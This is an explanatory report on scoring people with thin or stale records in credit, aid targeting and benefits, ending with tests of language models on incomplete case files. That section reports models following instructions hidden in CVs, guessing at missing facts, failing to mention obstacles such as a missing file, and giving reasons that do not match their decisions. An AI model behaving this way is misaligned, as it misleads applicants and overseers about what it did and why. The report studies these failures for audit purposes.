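| Living in mostly Black or Hispanic areas | 80.2 | 88.1 |
| Living elsewhere | 86.4 | 91.0 |

The gap between low-income people and everyone else shrank from 13.2 to 5.3 points. The credit score was much less accurate for thin files than for thick ones, but the new model was almost equally accurate for both. It also gave less weight to length of history, 8 per cent compared with 15 per cent for FICO.

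The two teams disagree partly because they tested different things. Blattner and Nelson's null result comes from testing separate models for each ethnic or income group. Their best model did beat VantageScore for minority applicants, at 84.0 per cent against 77.4 on the same test data, though the gap between groups narrowed only from 5.5 to 4.7 points. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, while Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, so their figures could both be right. A lender can reasonably expect a better model to help people with thin files, but how much it helps will depend on who applies.

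The result may not hold for the shortest files. Albanesi and Vamossy call a file thin if it covers less than ten years or has fewer than three types of loan, so someone with nine years of payments has a thin file. Good accuracy across that group doesn't show that the model works for someone with six months of history.

A more accurate score can also be a lower one. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within four years, compared with 47 per cent of white borrowers. A score that predicted these differences better would widen the average gap between the groups. Yet among people who didn't fall that far behind in the following four years, Black borrowers' scores had been 71 points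 lower on average than white borrowers'. Even among people with no late payments from 1997 to 2020, the gap was about 13 points.

Both findings can be true, because when groups default at different rates, an imperfect score can't match actual defaults in each group and also give equal scores to everyone who will repay. Bakker and colleagues also suggest that some thin files result from missed payments in early adulthood, which make later credit harder to get. More data would help the reliable borrowers whom a lender now mistakes for riskier ones, but it wouldn't raise everyone's score.

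### Files that go stale in old age

A person who pays off the mortgage and stops using credit cards can lose their FICO score six months after a lender last reports to the credit bureau, even after decades of repaying on time. A credit file with no recent activity is called stale. About 15 million American adults had a stale file in 2020, according to the CFPB's corrected figures.

FICO is right that old evidence deserves less weight, since people's health and income change, but the weight needn't fall to zero. Suppose Norma stopped borrowing after ten years of on-time payments, with a personal default rate of 4 per cent and a group rate of 12 per cent. The formula would have put her risk at 5.3 per cent when she stopped. If old evidence loses half its value every two years, those 120 months count as 7.5 months eight years later, and her estimated risk rises to 10.1 per cent. A lender could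 measure how quickly old evidence loses value by looking at customers who returned after a long break.

The main bureau scores don't use age, but Regulation B allows a lender to use it in its own scoring system if the system is statistically sound. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. A lender may also favour older applicants, so it could lawfully give Norma extra points for being 74.

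Some lenders use different scorecards for different ages. If one card covers people in their twenties and another covers everyone else, the regulation doesn't treat the second card as scoring older applicants by age. If a lender makes a card for a narrower age range that includes older people, the card must not count their age against them. In a manual review, staff can consider age only as it bears on something relevant, such as whether retirement income will last as long as the loan. The regulation gives the example of an older applicant who has lived at her address only a short time because she recently retired and moved, which is close to Norma's situation.

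A lender can still require a recently active account, a rule that doesn't mention age but may exclude many older people who have stopped borrowing. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the CFPB removed the provisions under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its effects, from 21 July 2026. The regulation now covers neutral criteria only where someone designed or applied them as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to advantage or disadvantage people. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the change. Whatever the courts decide, a lender can measure how many older applicants its rule excludes.

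### Checking and improving a scoring system

An auditor should test a scoring model separately by length of history and by time since the last activity, because new files and stale ones may carry different risks. For each group, the auditor should compare predicted with actual defaults and measure how often the model gives a borrower who defaults a higher risk than one who repays. Both measures are needed because a model that gives everyone with a short file a 10 per cent risk is calibrated if 10 per cent of them default, but it ranks them no better than chance. The auditor should report results for people without a score separately.

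The auditor should also use random approvals to estimate how many applicants rejected at the cut-off would have repaid. If the default rate in a band is about 10 per cent, roughly 860 loans are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points.

In simulations, Blattner and Nelson found that noise alone can cause a score to be calibrated differently for two ethnic groups if their underlying risks differ, so that one group defaults more often than the other at the same score. Adding points for one group wouldn't reduce the noise, so an auditor can't assume it would fix the difference.

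A separate model for short files may help even though separate models for ethnic groups did not. It can be fitted to the few facts that such files contain, and it can avoid comparing people with the wrong group. Suppose 30 per cent of a lender's unscored applicants are former borrowers with clean but stale files, who default at a rate of 5 per cent, and the rest default at 15 per cent. The average is 12 per cent, so a lender with a cut-off of 8 per cent refuses them all. If it separated the two groups, it could accept former borrowers like Norma without any new information about them. But the separate model will be trained on fewer examples, so the lender should use it only if it beats the general model on short files that were not used to train either.

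Small starter limits let a lender learn whether new customers repay while risking less money. If it gives $300 of credit to each of 1,000 new customers and 12 per cent default, it loses at most $36,000, compared with $360,000 for limits of $3,000. It can then raise the limit for customers who pay on time. The lender should report these accounts to the bureaus so that other lenders can use the record too. After six months, a reported account can meet FICO's minimum for a score, though in the earlier example a six-month record carried only a fifth of the weight.

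A starter account can also begin a bad credit record. By age 25, according to Bakker and colleagues, 31 per cent of white Americans and over 69 per cent of Black Americans have a payment on file that was at least 90 days late, often on a credit card, a student loan or a bill in collection. A low limit keeps the debt small, but a missed payment still damages a short file, so the lender should offer reminders and automatic payments from the start. A $300 limit also wouldn't pay for Norma's dental work. A lender could instead release the $3,000 in stages, paying the dentist for each treatment once she has repaid part of the cost of the previous one.

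## Adding new sources of data, and what they cost

A starter loan takes months to produce a record, but an applicant may already have useful records outside the credit bureaus. Each kind of alternative data helps only some people with thin files.

| Source | Who gains a record | Who still has none |
|---|---|---|
| Bank cash flow | People with an account but no recent borrowing | People without an account |
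| Rent | Tenants who pay through a bank, or whose landlord reports payments | Lodgers and tenants who pay cash |
| Utility and phone bills | People with a bill in their own name | Prepaid customers, and people whose partner's name is on the bill |
| Device and browsing traces | People who shop or apply online | People who are offline |
| Mobile-phone metadata | Regular users of their own SIM card | People with no phone or a new SIM |
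| The applicant's own statements | Most people who can fill in a form | People who can't supply proof, if the lender wants it |

### Bank cash flow

In *cash-flow underwriting*, a lender looks at an applicant's bank account records, including regular income, bills and days with a low balance. If Norma's pension goes into an account, the lender can see it arrive every month. But she pays her rent in cash, so the lender will see only the withdrawals.

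The research organisation FinRegLab tested cash-flow data in 2019, using records from six non-bank lenders. Cash-flow measures generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and they helped to separate safer from riskier borrowers with similar scores. But lenders can observe repayment only for applicants who receive loans (the selective labels problem), so the results may not hold for those they refused.

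Lenders usually get the data through *open banking*, in which a customer lets another firm read their account. This usually requires the customer's online banking username and password. Shah (2026) argues in an opinion article, *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, that this requirement needlessly leaves out people who don't bank online. A lender can include them by accepting paper statements.

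In the US, the CFPB's existing rule forbids banks to charge other firms for access to customers' data, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported in August that the bureau was moving to lift the ban. The Trump administration was then reviewing the proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on the fees the proposal allowed. Fees would matter most for small loans. A $5 charge is 1.7 per cent of a $300 starter loan but less than 0.2 per cent of the $3,000 that Norma wants.

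### Rent and household bills

In 2021 Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, began counting rent payments found in applicants' bank statements. It looked at a sample of applicants who had not owned a home in the previous three years and whom its software had not recommended. It estimated that 17 per cent of them could have qualified if the software had counted their rent. Fannie Mae ignores missed rent payments, so applicants risk little. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people would have defaulted.

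Reporting rent to a credit bureau can lower a tenant's credit score. A landlord who reports every payment also reports the late ones, including rent withheld over a broken boiler. Services that report only on-time payments avoid this, but a new rent account can still lower the score by reducing the average age of the tenant's accounts.

Reporting rent can also cost money. Tucker notes that the company RealPage charges renters $5 a month to report their rent, and that small landlords may find reporting too much trouble to set up. Bureaus don't have to include rent payments, and lenders don't have to consider them. Nobody knows how much rent data would improve the accuracy of scores or whether it would narrow racial gaps, and Tucker warns that forcing landlords to report could raise rents. It makes sense for a tenant to check whether the lender's score counts rent before paying $60 a year to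 report it.

Rent payments have often not counted in mortgage decisions, because lenders have long relied on older FICO scores that leave them out. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies. That score includes rent, utility and phone payments, but only if someone reports them to a credit bureau.

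Many utility and phone companies report a customer to a credit bureau only after sending an unpaid bill to a debt collector, so the record can hurt customers but not help them. Reporting every payment would count in favor of people who pay reliably, but it would also add late payments to the records of people who fall behind on heating bills each winter and catch up in spring.

### Device traces and applicants' statements

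Customers leave digital traces when they visit an online shop, and these can help predict whether they will pay. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 purchases from a German shop that let customers pay after delivery. They predicted default from ten of these traces, such as device type, email provider and time of day. When a customer who defaulted was compared with one who paid, the traces ranked the defaulter as riskier about 70 per cent of the time. A credit bureau score did so 68 per cent of the time, and the two combined did so 74 per cent of the time.

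That is impressive for data that cost almost nothing to collect. But an expensive phone is partly a sign of income, so a lender that uses these traces may give low scores to poor people who would have repaid. Customers can also switch email providers once they know that lenders consider it.

Applicants can tell a lender about their education and work. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studied an American lending platform that combined this information with credit data. It estimated that under a traditional model, applicants would have been 60 per cent more likely to be refused, and those approved would have paid higher interest rates. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. But they did have credit files, so the study offers little evidence about people with none.

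### Phone records and emergency cash in Togo

The best-documented use of a new data source for people without income records comes from Togo, in West Africa. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, the government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, didn't cover poverty. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified by the occupations listed on the voter roll. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, but had enough money for only 29 per cent of the people who registered.

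Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this expansion.

1. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
2. They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons, and estimated how poor each one was with a proxy means test.
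3. With the subscribers' consent, they matched the answers to *metadata* from the two phone companies. Metadata show when, where and for how long someone calls, and how much mobile data and mobile money they use, but not what they say.
4. Software turned each person's metadata into about a thousand measures and learned which patterns went with poverty. It then gave other subscribers a poverty score, and the programme paid the registrants with the lowest estimated wealth.

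The most useful measures included the places people called from, night-time calls, and the use of mobile data and mobile money. Total spending on calls and texts was a poor substitute for the full model.

The researchers compared the method with others by counting how many of the poorest 29 per cent each would miss, both in the rural programme and in a hypothetical nationwide one.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural (%) | Exclusion error, nationwide (%) |
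|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
| Registry with a ten-question poverty scorecard | Not tested | 40 |
| Registry with a proxy means test | Not tested | 37 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |

Phone metadata cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing people by area. GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with the government, calls this "more accurate" by the same percentages, but the figures are proportional reductions in one kind of error, as in the fall from 67 to 53. Choosing farm workers first would have done slightly better nationwide and needed no phone records.

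Targeting by phone metadata produced exclusion errors 9 to 35 per cent higher than methods that need a full registry of households, but Togo had no such registry and no time to build one. The simulated proxy means test also looked better than a real one would, because it was newly fitted to the same survey.

The errors in the rural programme are also less certain than the table suggests. Phone interviews were too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used the proxy means test to decide who counted as poor. A version of that test fitted to rural households explained only 17 per cent of the variation in their consumption. In the nationwide data, every method looked more accurate when judged against the proxy means test than against consumption, so the rural errors would probably be larger than 53 per cent if measured against consumption.

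The model also lost accuracy quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

#### People without phones

People without a phone or SIM card got nothing, because the programme registered and paid everyone by phone. They are also missing from the comparison in the table. In a 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Households that gave no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

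The researchers found that the model did not tend to rank women as richer than they were. But they checked only households with phone records, so the finding doesn't apply to the two-thirds of rural women who had no phone. Someone could register with their own SIM card in a borrowed phone, but a new SIM has no history to score. About 27 per cent of registrations had no matching phone records.

In Togo, more people missed out because they didn't register than because the model rejected them. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model selected 61 per cent of the poor survey respondents who had registered. If these rates applied to 100 poor voters, 60 wouldn't try to register, 11 would try and fail, 11 would be rejected by the model and 18 would be paid. This estimate is rough because the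 rates come from different groups of people, but it suggests that Togo could have reached more poor people by helping them to apply than by improving the model.

### Tests in other countries

In a study in Afghanistan, how well phone data identified the poorest households depended heavily on how households without phones were ranked. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) first tested the method on 535 phone-owning households in poor villages. It identified 42 per cent of the poorest group, close to the 49 per cent identified by a survey of household assets. When the researchers added households without phones, the method was barely better than random choice if those households were ranked last, but again comparable to the surveys if they were ranked first.

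Ranking people without phones first works only if having no phone is a good sign of poverty and people don't hide their phones to qualify. In southern Bangladesh, the 4 per cent of households without phones were no poorer than the rest. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, surveyed 5,006 households there and measured how many of the poorest 21 per cent each method would reach. A proxy means test would reach 52 per cent of them, phone metadata 32 per cent, community selection 26 per cent and random choice 21 per cent. These figures don't support the claim by GiveDirectly, which ran the cash programme, that its phone method "rivaled traditional surveys on accuracy".

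When the researchers asked people how well off they were compared with their neighbours, their answers identified 30 per cent of the poorest group, almost as many as the phone metadata did. The answers also tracked consumption across the whole sample more closely than the metadata did. Respondents had nothing to gain by giving a false answer, so people might be less candid on a real application. But a programme could test this cheaply before asking for anyone's phone records.

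Phone metadata can still be worth using if a programme has little money per household. Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, in slides on the Bangladesh study, put the fixed cost at about $46,600 for phone metadata and $52,900 for a proxy means test. Each household screened adds $1.25 to the cost of the proxy test and almost nothing to the cost of the phone method. For 100,000 households, the proxy test costs about $178,000 and the phone method $46,600. The difference is under 3 per cent of a $5 million budget, so the more accurate proxy test is worth the money. If the proxy test costs $1.25 per household, phone metadata are the better choice only when the whole budget is below about $4 per household screened. At a more typical survey cost of $4, the threshold is $15.

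Accuracy also varies widely between countries. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with survey answers in four countries, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For household assets, agreement was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi's cities and 0.20 in one rural Afghan province. For income, it was close to 0 wherever it was tested, and for food security it was never above 0.17. Part of the accuracy in Togo came from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones, since the models did worse within either.

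Like proxy means tests, phone metadata therefore seem poor at detecting a recent loss of income, which is a drawback for emergency aid. Changes in someone's phone use over time might reveal such a loss, but these evaluations compared people at one point in time.

### When lenders come to expect the data

Suppose 1,000 applicants have no credit score. A new data source covers 600 of them, and the lender approves half of those. The vendor can report an approval rate of 50 per cent, but among all the unscored applicants the rate is 30 per cent. The 400 applicants the source does not cover still have no record.

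Those 400 may end up worse off. Suppose staff used to review unscored applicants by hand and approved 20 per cent of them, or 200 people, including 80 of the 400. If the lender stops these reviews because most applicants now have data, total approvals rise from 200 to 300, while approvals among the 400 fall from 80 to none.

The same thing can happen when sharing is voluntary. Suppose the 1,000 applicants have an average default rate of 12 per cent, and the lender offers a small loan to any group with a rate below 13 per cent. At first, everyone qualifies. Then the new source becomes available. Of the 600 people it covers, half default at 6 per cent and half at 18 per cent. Only the safer 300 share their data. The lender can't tell the riskier 300 from the 400 who have nothing to share, so it treats them as one group of 700. Their default rate is (300 × 18% + 400 × 12%) / 700, or 14.6 per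 cent, so the lender refuses them all, including the 400, who still default at 12 per cent.

A lender that adds a data source should compare approvals before and after, separately for the people the source covers and the people it misses. It should also let people keep applying the old way, without the new data. Both requirements are easy to write into a vendor contract, and an overall approval rate would not show that either is needed.

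### Expensive loans for people who become visible

Approval helps borrowers only if they can afford the loan. Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* that scoring systems can both shut poor people out of ordinary credit and single them out for predatory marketing. Bank data could make the predatory targeting easier, because they show when someone is paid and when that person is short of money.

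If Norma borrowed $3,000 at 12 per cent interest and repaid it over a year in equal monthly instalments, she would pay about $200 in interest. At 36 per cent she would pay about $620. Both loans count as approvals in a study of access to credit. A buyer should ask a vendor what prices newly approved borrowers pay and what share of them default, and should forbid the vendor from using application data for marketing.

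### Surveillance and immigration enforcement

A more basic objection is that people with thin records have to give up their privacy to get what others get without doing so. Madden and colleagues describe how American states have required single mothers on public assistance to submit to fingerprinting, drug tests and questions about their relationships, while better-off people claim tax relief on their mortgages without any of this. People's consent to such checks means little if they would go without food by refusing.

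Phone metadata are particularly revealing. According to *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024), they can expose a person's sexual orientation, religion and political preferences. They also cover the people an applicant calls, who have not applied themselves. They usually have more than one use. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists cases in which phone companies' records helped to map poverty, follow people's movements after disasters and predict the spread of disease.

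Careful design can reduce the exposure. In Bangladesh, the researchers sent their code to the phone companies, whose staff ran it and returned only summary measures for households that had agreed, so the researchers never saw the raw call records. Another method, *differential privacy*, adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one person. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications* found that programmes could often gain a lot of privacy this way for a small loss of accuracy. Neither method protects applicants from an agency that holds the results and wants to use them against them.

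This is a real danger for undocumented people. Tucker describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump to cut federal spending, used housing data to find public housing residents who lived with someone undocumented. It aimed to exclude the whole household, including US citizens. A family that gave accurate details to get a home could later lose the home because of those details. This supports Albert and Delano's view that people building a system should ask who benefits before trying to include everyone.

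A promise not to share data offers limited protection, because a later government can break it. Not keeping the data is safer. A housing office that needs to know whether a family's income is below a limit can check the documents, record "yes" and return them. It can also avoid asking about household members whose details don't affect the decision. Keeping fewer records makes fraud harder to investigate afterwards, so an agency has to weigh that against the harm the records could do.

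### Chosen and imposed absence

Tucker responds to the fear of mass surveillance by proposing to exempt people who have consciously chosen to leave no data, such as those who avoid credit cards and smartphones. The principle is appealing, but a system would need some way to distinguish these people from those who lack data for other reasons.

A blank field looks the same in both cases, and many people don't fit either description. Norma may pay her rent in cash because she prefers to, or because her landlord won't take anything else. An undocumented man who stays away from a clinic has chosen to, but under threat. Tucker says her proposal would help survivors of domestic violence who use an alias, although they have hidden their records on purpose.

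Asking people why they have no record wouldn't solve the problem. A lender could treat a ticked "I prefer not to share" box as data and hold it against the applicant, as in the example of the 700. Some people also couldn't explain the gap without revealing what they were hiding.

In most cases the system doesn't need the reason a record is missing. An auditor can count everyone with a missing record without asking why or trying to fill the gap. A lender or agency can offer all of them the same alternative ways to qualify, without treating data they don't share as evidence of risk. Some people with something to hide will use those routes too, so a lender may want to keep the first loan small. Norma could then show her rent receipts, or keep them private and start with $300.

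## Using language models to judge incomplete case files

A credit-scoring formula can't use a letter from Norma about her rent, but a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, can read it along with the rest of her file. A formula always handles a gap the way its developer chose, while a language model has no fixed rule unless someone gives it one. When it processes Norma's application for home help, it might flag that one doctor's visit in two years reveals little about her hips, and produce a question about whether she has trouble getting to appointments. Or it might rank her low on the unstated assumption that she is healthy.

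Ordinary software can also prompt for a missing item, but only if someone has put that item on a list. A language model may detect other gaps, such as nine months without an address in a tenancy application.

*An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (2025) describes how a model handled two incomplete questions about British benefits. When someone asked whether "this country" had a social security agreement with the UK, the model asked which country they meant. When someone asked "Can I get Housing Benefit?", it gave a wrong answer and corrected it only after the person said more about their circumstances. An applicant whose file a model reads overnight has no chance to correct such a mistake.

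### Tests on applicants' files

Researchers have published few direct tests of how language models treat people with sparse files, and seemingly none in tenancy screening. In *JevRisk*, the closest test in lending, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave real loan applications to Jev, a language model that returns the probability that the answer to a question is "yes". They asked Jev whether the applicant's occupation and income type make difficulty repaying likely, and whether this applicant will have difficulty, then multiplied the two probabilities to get a risk score.

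About 31 per cent of the applicants had no occupation on file. Jev's median answer to the first question was 0.21 for them and 0.14 for everyone else. This difference alone would raise a risk score by half, for example from 0.056 to 0.084 if the second answer were 0.40.

The researchers concluded that Jev was reacting to the empty field, and their system now uses 0.14 for anyone whose occupation is not stated. This is a sensible precaution, but the two medians come from different people. The question also covered income type, which the applications did give, so some of the difference may come from income type. The repair is also incomplete, because Jev's input still includes the words "not stated" when it answers the second question.

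*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, varying which qualifications each CV showed. The models' numerical scores generally reflected these differences better than their pass-or-fail answers. Their decisions often didn't match the reasons they gave. The test counts a model as correct when it marks down a CV that doesn't show a required qualification, so it can't show how the model treats someone who has the qualification but left it out.

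In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle missing facts, using 635 insurance applications they created for imaginary small businesses. In 127 of them, the deciding fact was missing from every source, so the right response was to refer the case to a person. GPT-5.2 referred 57 per cent of these cases when it read each application in a single pass. A staged system that used the same model, but checked for missing facts and reviewed its reasoning before deciding, referred 84 per cent. The published accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong guesses tended to help or hurt the applicants.

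A model that asks for more evidence must also ask for the right evidence. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 680 decision points from 104 real financial-risk reviews at one company. The human reviewer had asked for more evidence at 583 of these points and gone ahead at the rest. The best model, Ling-2.6-1T, also asked at 97 per cent of the 583, and 83 per cent of its requests matched something the case lacked, so it succeeded at about 80 per cent of them. Qwen3.7-Max's requests matched more often, at 88 per cent, but it asked at only 58 per cent of the 583 points and so succeeded at only 51 per cent.

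All 32 models in the comparison agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had asked for more evidence than when they had gone ahead without it, with a median gap of 46 percentage points. Many models therefore often asked for evidence when a reviewer had not. The reviewers' choices weren't necessarily the best ones, but each needless request could send Norma looking for another document.

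### Why a model may guess despite noticing a gap

Zhong and colleagues made the models choose between asking and going ahead, but models seem to ask much less when they aren't given that choice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. They asked even less when the software supplied them with documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This could be a problem with case files, since even a long file can lack a document that the decision depends on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. These models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem had no solution, but failed to say so.

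*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of this kind, gave 20 models over 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly any better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24 per cent less often on average than the models they were built from, and often made up the missing facts. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed essential facts from finance exam questions and found that general-purpose models tended to guess, while most models specialised in finance failed to identify clearly what was missing.

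AbstentionBench tested older models, but some of the newest still guess often. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed at factual questions they could not answer correctly. The rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

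These results are only indirect evidence about applicants. AbstentionBench and RealFin use questions that clearly lack information, while a benefit file may look complete even when it lacks the fact that matters. FinRiskAtlas uses real cases, but its test of whether models ask for evidence scores the requests, not the decisions that follow. None of these tests compares results for people with thin files against those for people with full files, so a buyer has to make that comparison.

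### A paired deletion test

An auditor can give a model the same person's file twice, once complete and once with some records deleted.

1. Collect complete files from past cases with known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid.
2. Find out which records real thin-file applicants tend to lack together. Someone who lives on cash may have neither bank statements nor a card history, so deleting one field at random wouldn't imitate their file.
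3. Copy each complete file and delete one of these groups of records. Also remove any mention of them elsewhere, such as "see attached statement".
4. Make a second copy with nothing deleted but with a different layout and wording, as a control.
5. Submit every version in a separate session. Record the decision, the model's stated confidence and any request for information. Require a provisional decision even if the model asks for more, so that every pair can be compared.

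The control is necessary because presentation alone can change a decision. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that screening decisions were unstable when the same evidence about a job candidate was presented differently. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes a pair of loan applications with the same financial details. A model approved the one in flawless English and rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors, citing the credit score. Both applications had the same score, so an auditor can't rely on the model's explanation to show what changed its decision.

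Suppose a lender tests 200 files and gets these results:

| Change from the complete file | Records deleted | Only layout and wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision turns against the applicant | 30 | 9 |
| Decision turns in the applicant's favour | 6 | 5 |
| Decision stays the same | 164 | 186 |
| Net change against applicants | 12 points | 2 points |

Deleting records changed 36 decisions, 30 in one direction and 6 in the other. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 14,000 tests. The net change is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. The control suggests that about two of those points come from presentation and about ten from the missing records.

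The known outcomes show whether the changes were mistakes. Suppose 26 of the 30 newly refused applicants had repaid their loans, and so had 4 of the 6 newly approved. With the shortened files, the model wrongly refuses 22 more people (26 − 4) and avoids only two more defaults (4 − 2). If it was right about 160 of the 200 complete files, it is right about 140 of the shortened ones, so its accuracy has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent. If its average stated confidence has fallen only from 84 to 82 per cent, staff will get little warning of the drop in accuracy.

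Suppose the model's output also includes requests for information on 60 of the shortened files, and 45 of those requests name a deleted record. The model has then identified a missing record in 45 of 200 files, or 22.5 per cent. The auditor can restore the requested records and count how many of the 30 refusals the model reverses. The auditor can also count requests on the complete files to measure how often the model makes unnecessary ones.

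The test measures how missing records affect the model, but it can't show whether the model judges real thin-file applicants correctly. A borrower whose bank statements an auditor deleted may differ in many ways from someone who never had an account. Outcomes are also known only for people the lender approved (the selective labels problem).

### Comparing a file with the person's own account

The deletion test can't find a fact that the form never asked for. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose comparing the data a system holds about people with what those people write about themselves. In their example, a bank asks how long applicants have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment well for most people but unfairly disadvantage someone who has just changed jobs.

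A person's account can add facts or detail, leave something out, or contradict the file. Norma's letter to the lender might add her years of rent payments and contradict an old address. Elstner and Potthast consider omissions less important, because the system still has whatever the person left out.

In a test of the method, six language models wrote 30,000 loan letters based on 1,000 applicants in a German credit dataset. Two experts marked up 47 of the letters and found an average of about 24 additions per letter. This total is called the fidelity score, but despite the name, a higher score means the file captures less of the person's account. An automatic comparison of the wording matched the experts' totals only loosely, with a correlation of at most 0.48, where 1 is perfect.

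The idea is more useful than the score. The researchers told the models to invent plausible details, so the 24 additions don't show what real applicants would add. The total also rises when an applicant writes more, and a filing cabinet adds as much to it as a steady job. Elstner and Potthast acknowledge that no particular score counts as good, and suggest that experts could weight the additions by relevance.

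The county could use a simpler version for home help. It could ask 100 residents with thin medical files and 100 with full ones to describe their daily difficulties, by phone if they prefer, and count how many in each group mention a fact that would change their ranking. If 40 people in the first group did, compared with 10 in the second, the county would know that its data work less well for the first group.

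Elstner and Potthast would use these accounts only to check the data, not to decide the case. A system that used them in decisions would have to guard against exaggeration and hidden instructions to the software. Roy and colleagues found that models followed instructions hidden in CVs up to about 96 per cent of the time. Clearly separating the applicant's text from the screening rules cut this to below 6 per cent.

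### Getting a model to ask

Written instructions are the easiest way to change a model's behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a standing instruction that described when not to answer. The models then declined to answer unanswerable questions more often, without declining many more answerable ones. The researchers doubt that this fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. An agency could tell a model to treat missing facts as unknown, name them, and explain which ones could change the decision. The agency should then repeat the deletion test, since an instruction that works on exam questions may not work on its files.

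**A required list of facts** makes it harder for the model to stop asking questions too soon. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated households and 82 New York City schemes, including benefits. A language model turned the rules for each scheme into a short program that was not allowed to use default values. The program started with an empty file and stopped whenever it needed a missing fact. The model then asked the household for that fact, and the program ran again with the answer.

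The researchers scored each method from 0 to 100, combining how many eligible households it finds with how often it is right when it calls a household eligible. GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it chose its own questions (random guessing scored 36.3) and 55.6 with the program, while the number of questions hardly changed. With the program, exclusion error fell from 75 to 33 per cent among households meant to resemble the city's population, but rose from 54 to 61 per cent among households chosen to test as many different rules as possible. These figures are a rough guide, because GPT-4o is now an old model and the researchers ran the tests only once.

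The instructions also affected the results. When GPT-4o worked without the program, its prompt told it to make its "best guess" if eligibility was unclear. The program couldn't handle the answer "I don't know", which people with thin records may often have to give. A working system therefore needs to accept that answer and offer another way to establish the missing fact.

Training can reward a model for asking for missing information, but common methods may reward guessing instead. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a question earns nothing, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, more than asking does. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point and a useful question earns 0.2, guessing scores higher on average only when the model is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

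Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through successive stages of training. The models became worse at withholding an answer when context was missing, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. A later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made them withhold answers less often overall. *Knowing but Not Showing* calls for training that rewards clarifying questions, but there is little evidence yet on whether this would improve decisions about people. Too large a reward could also lead models to ask needless questions.

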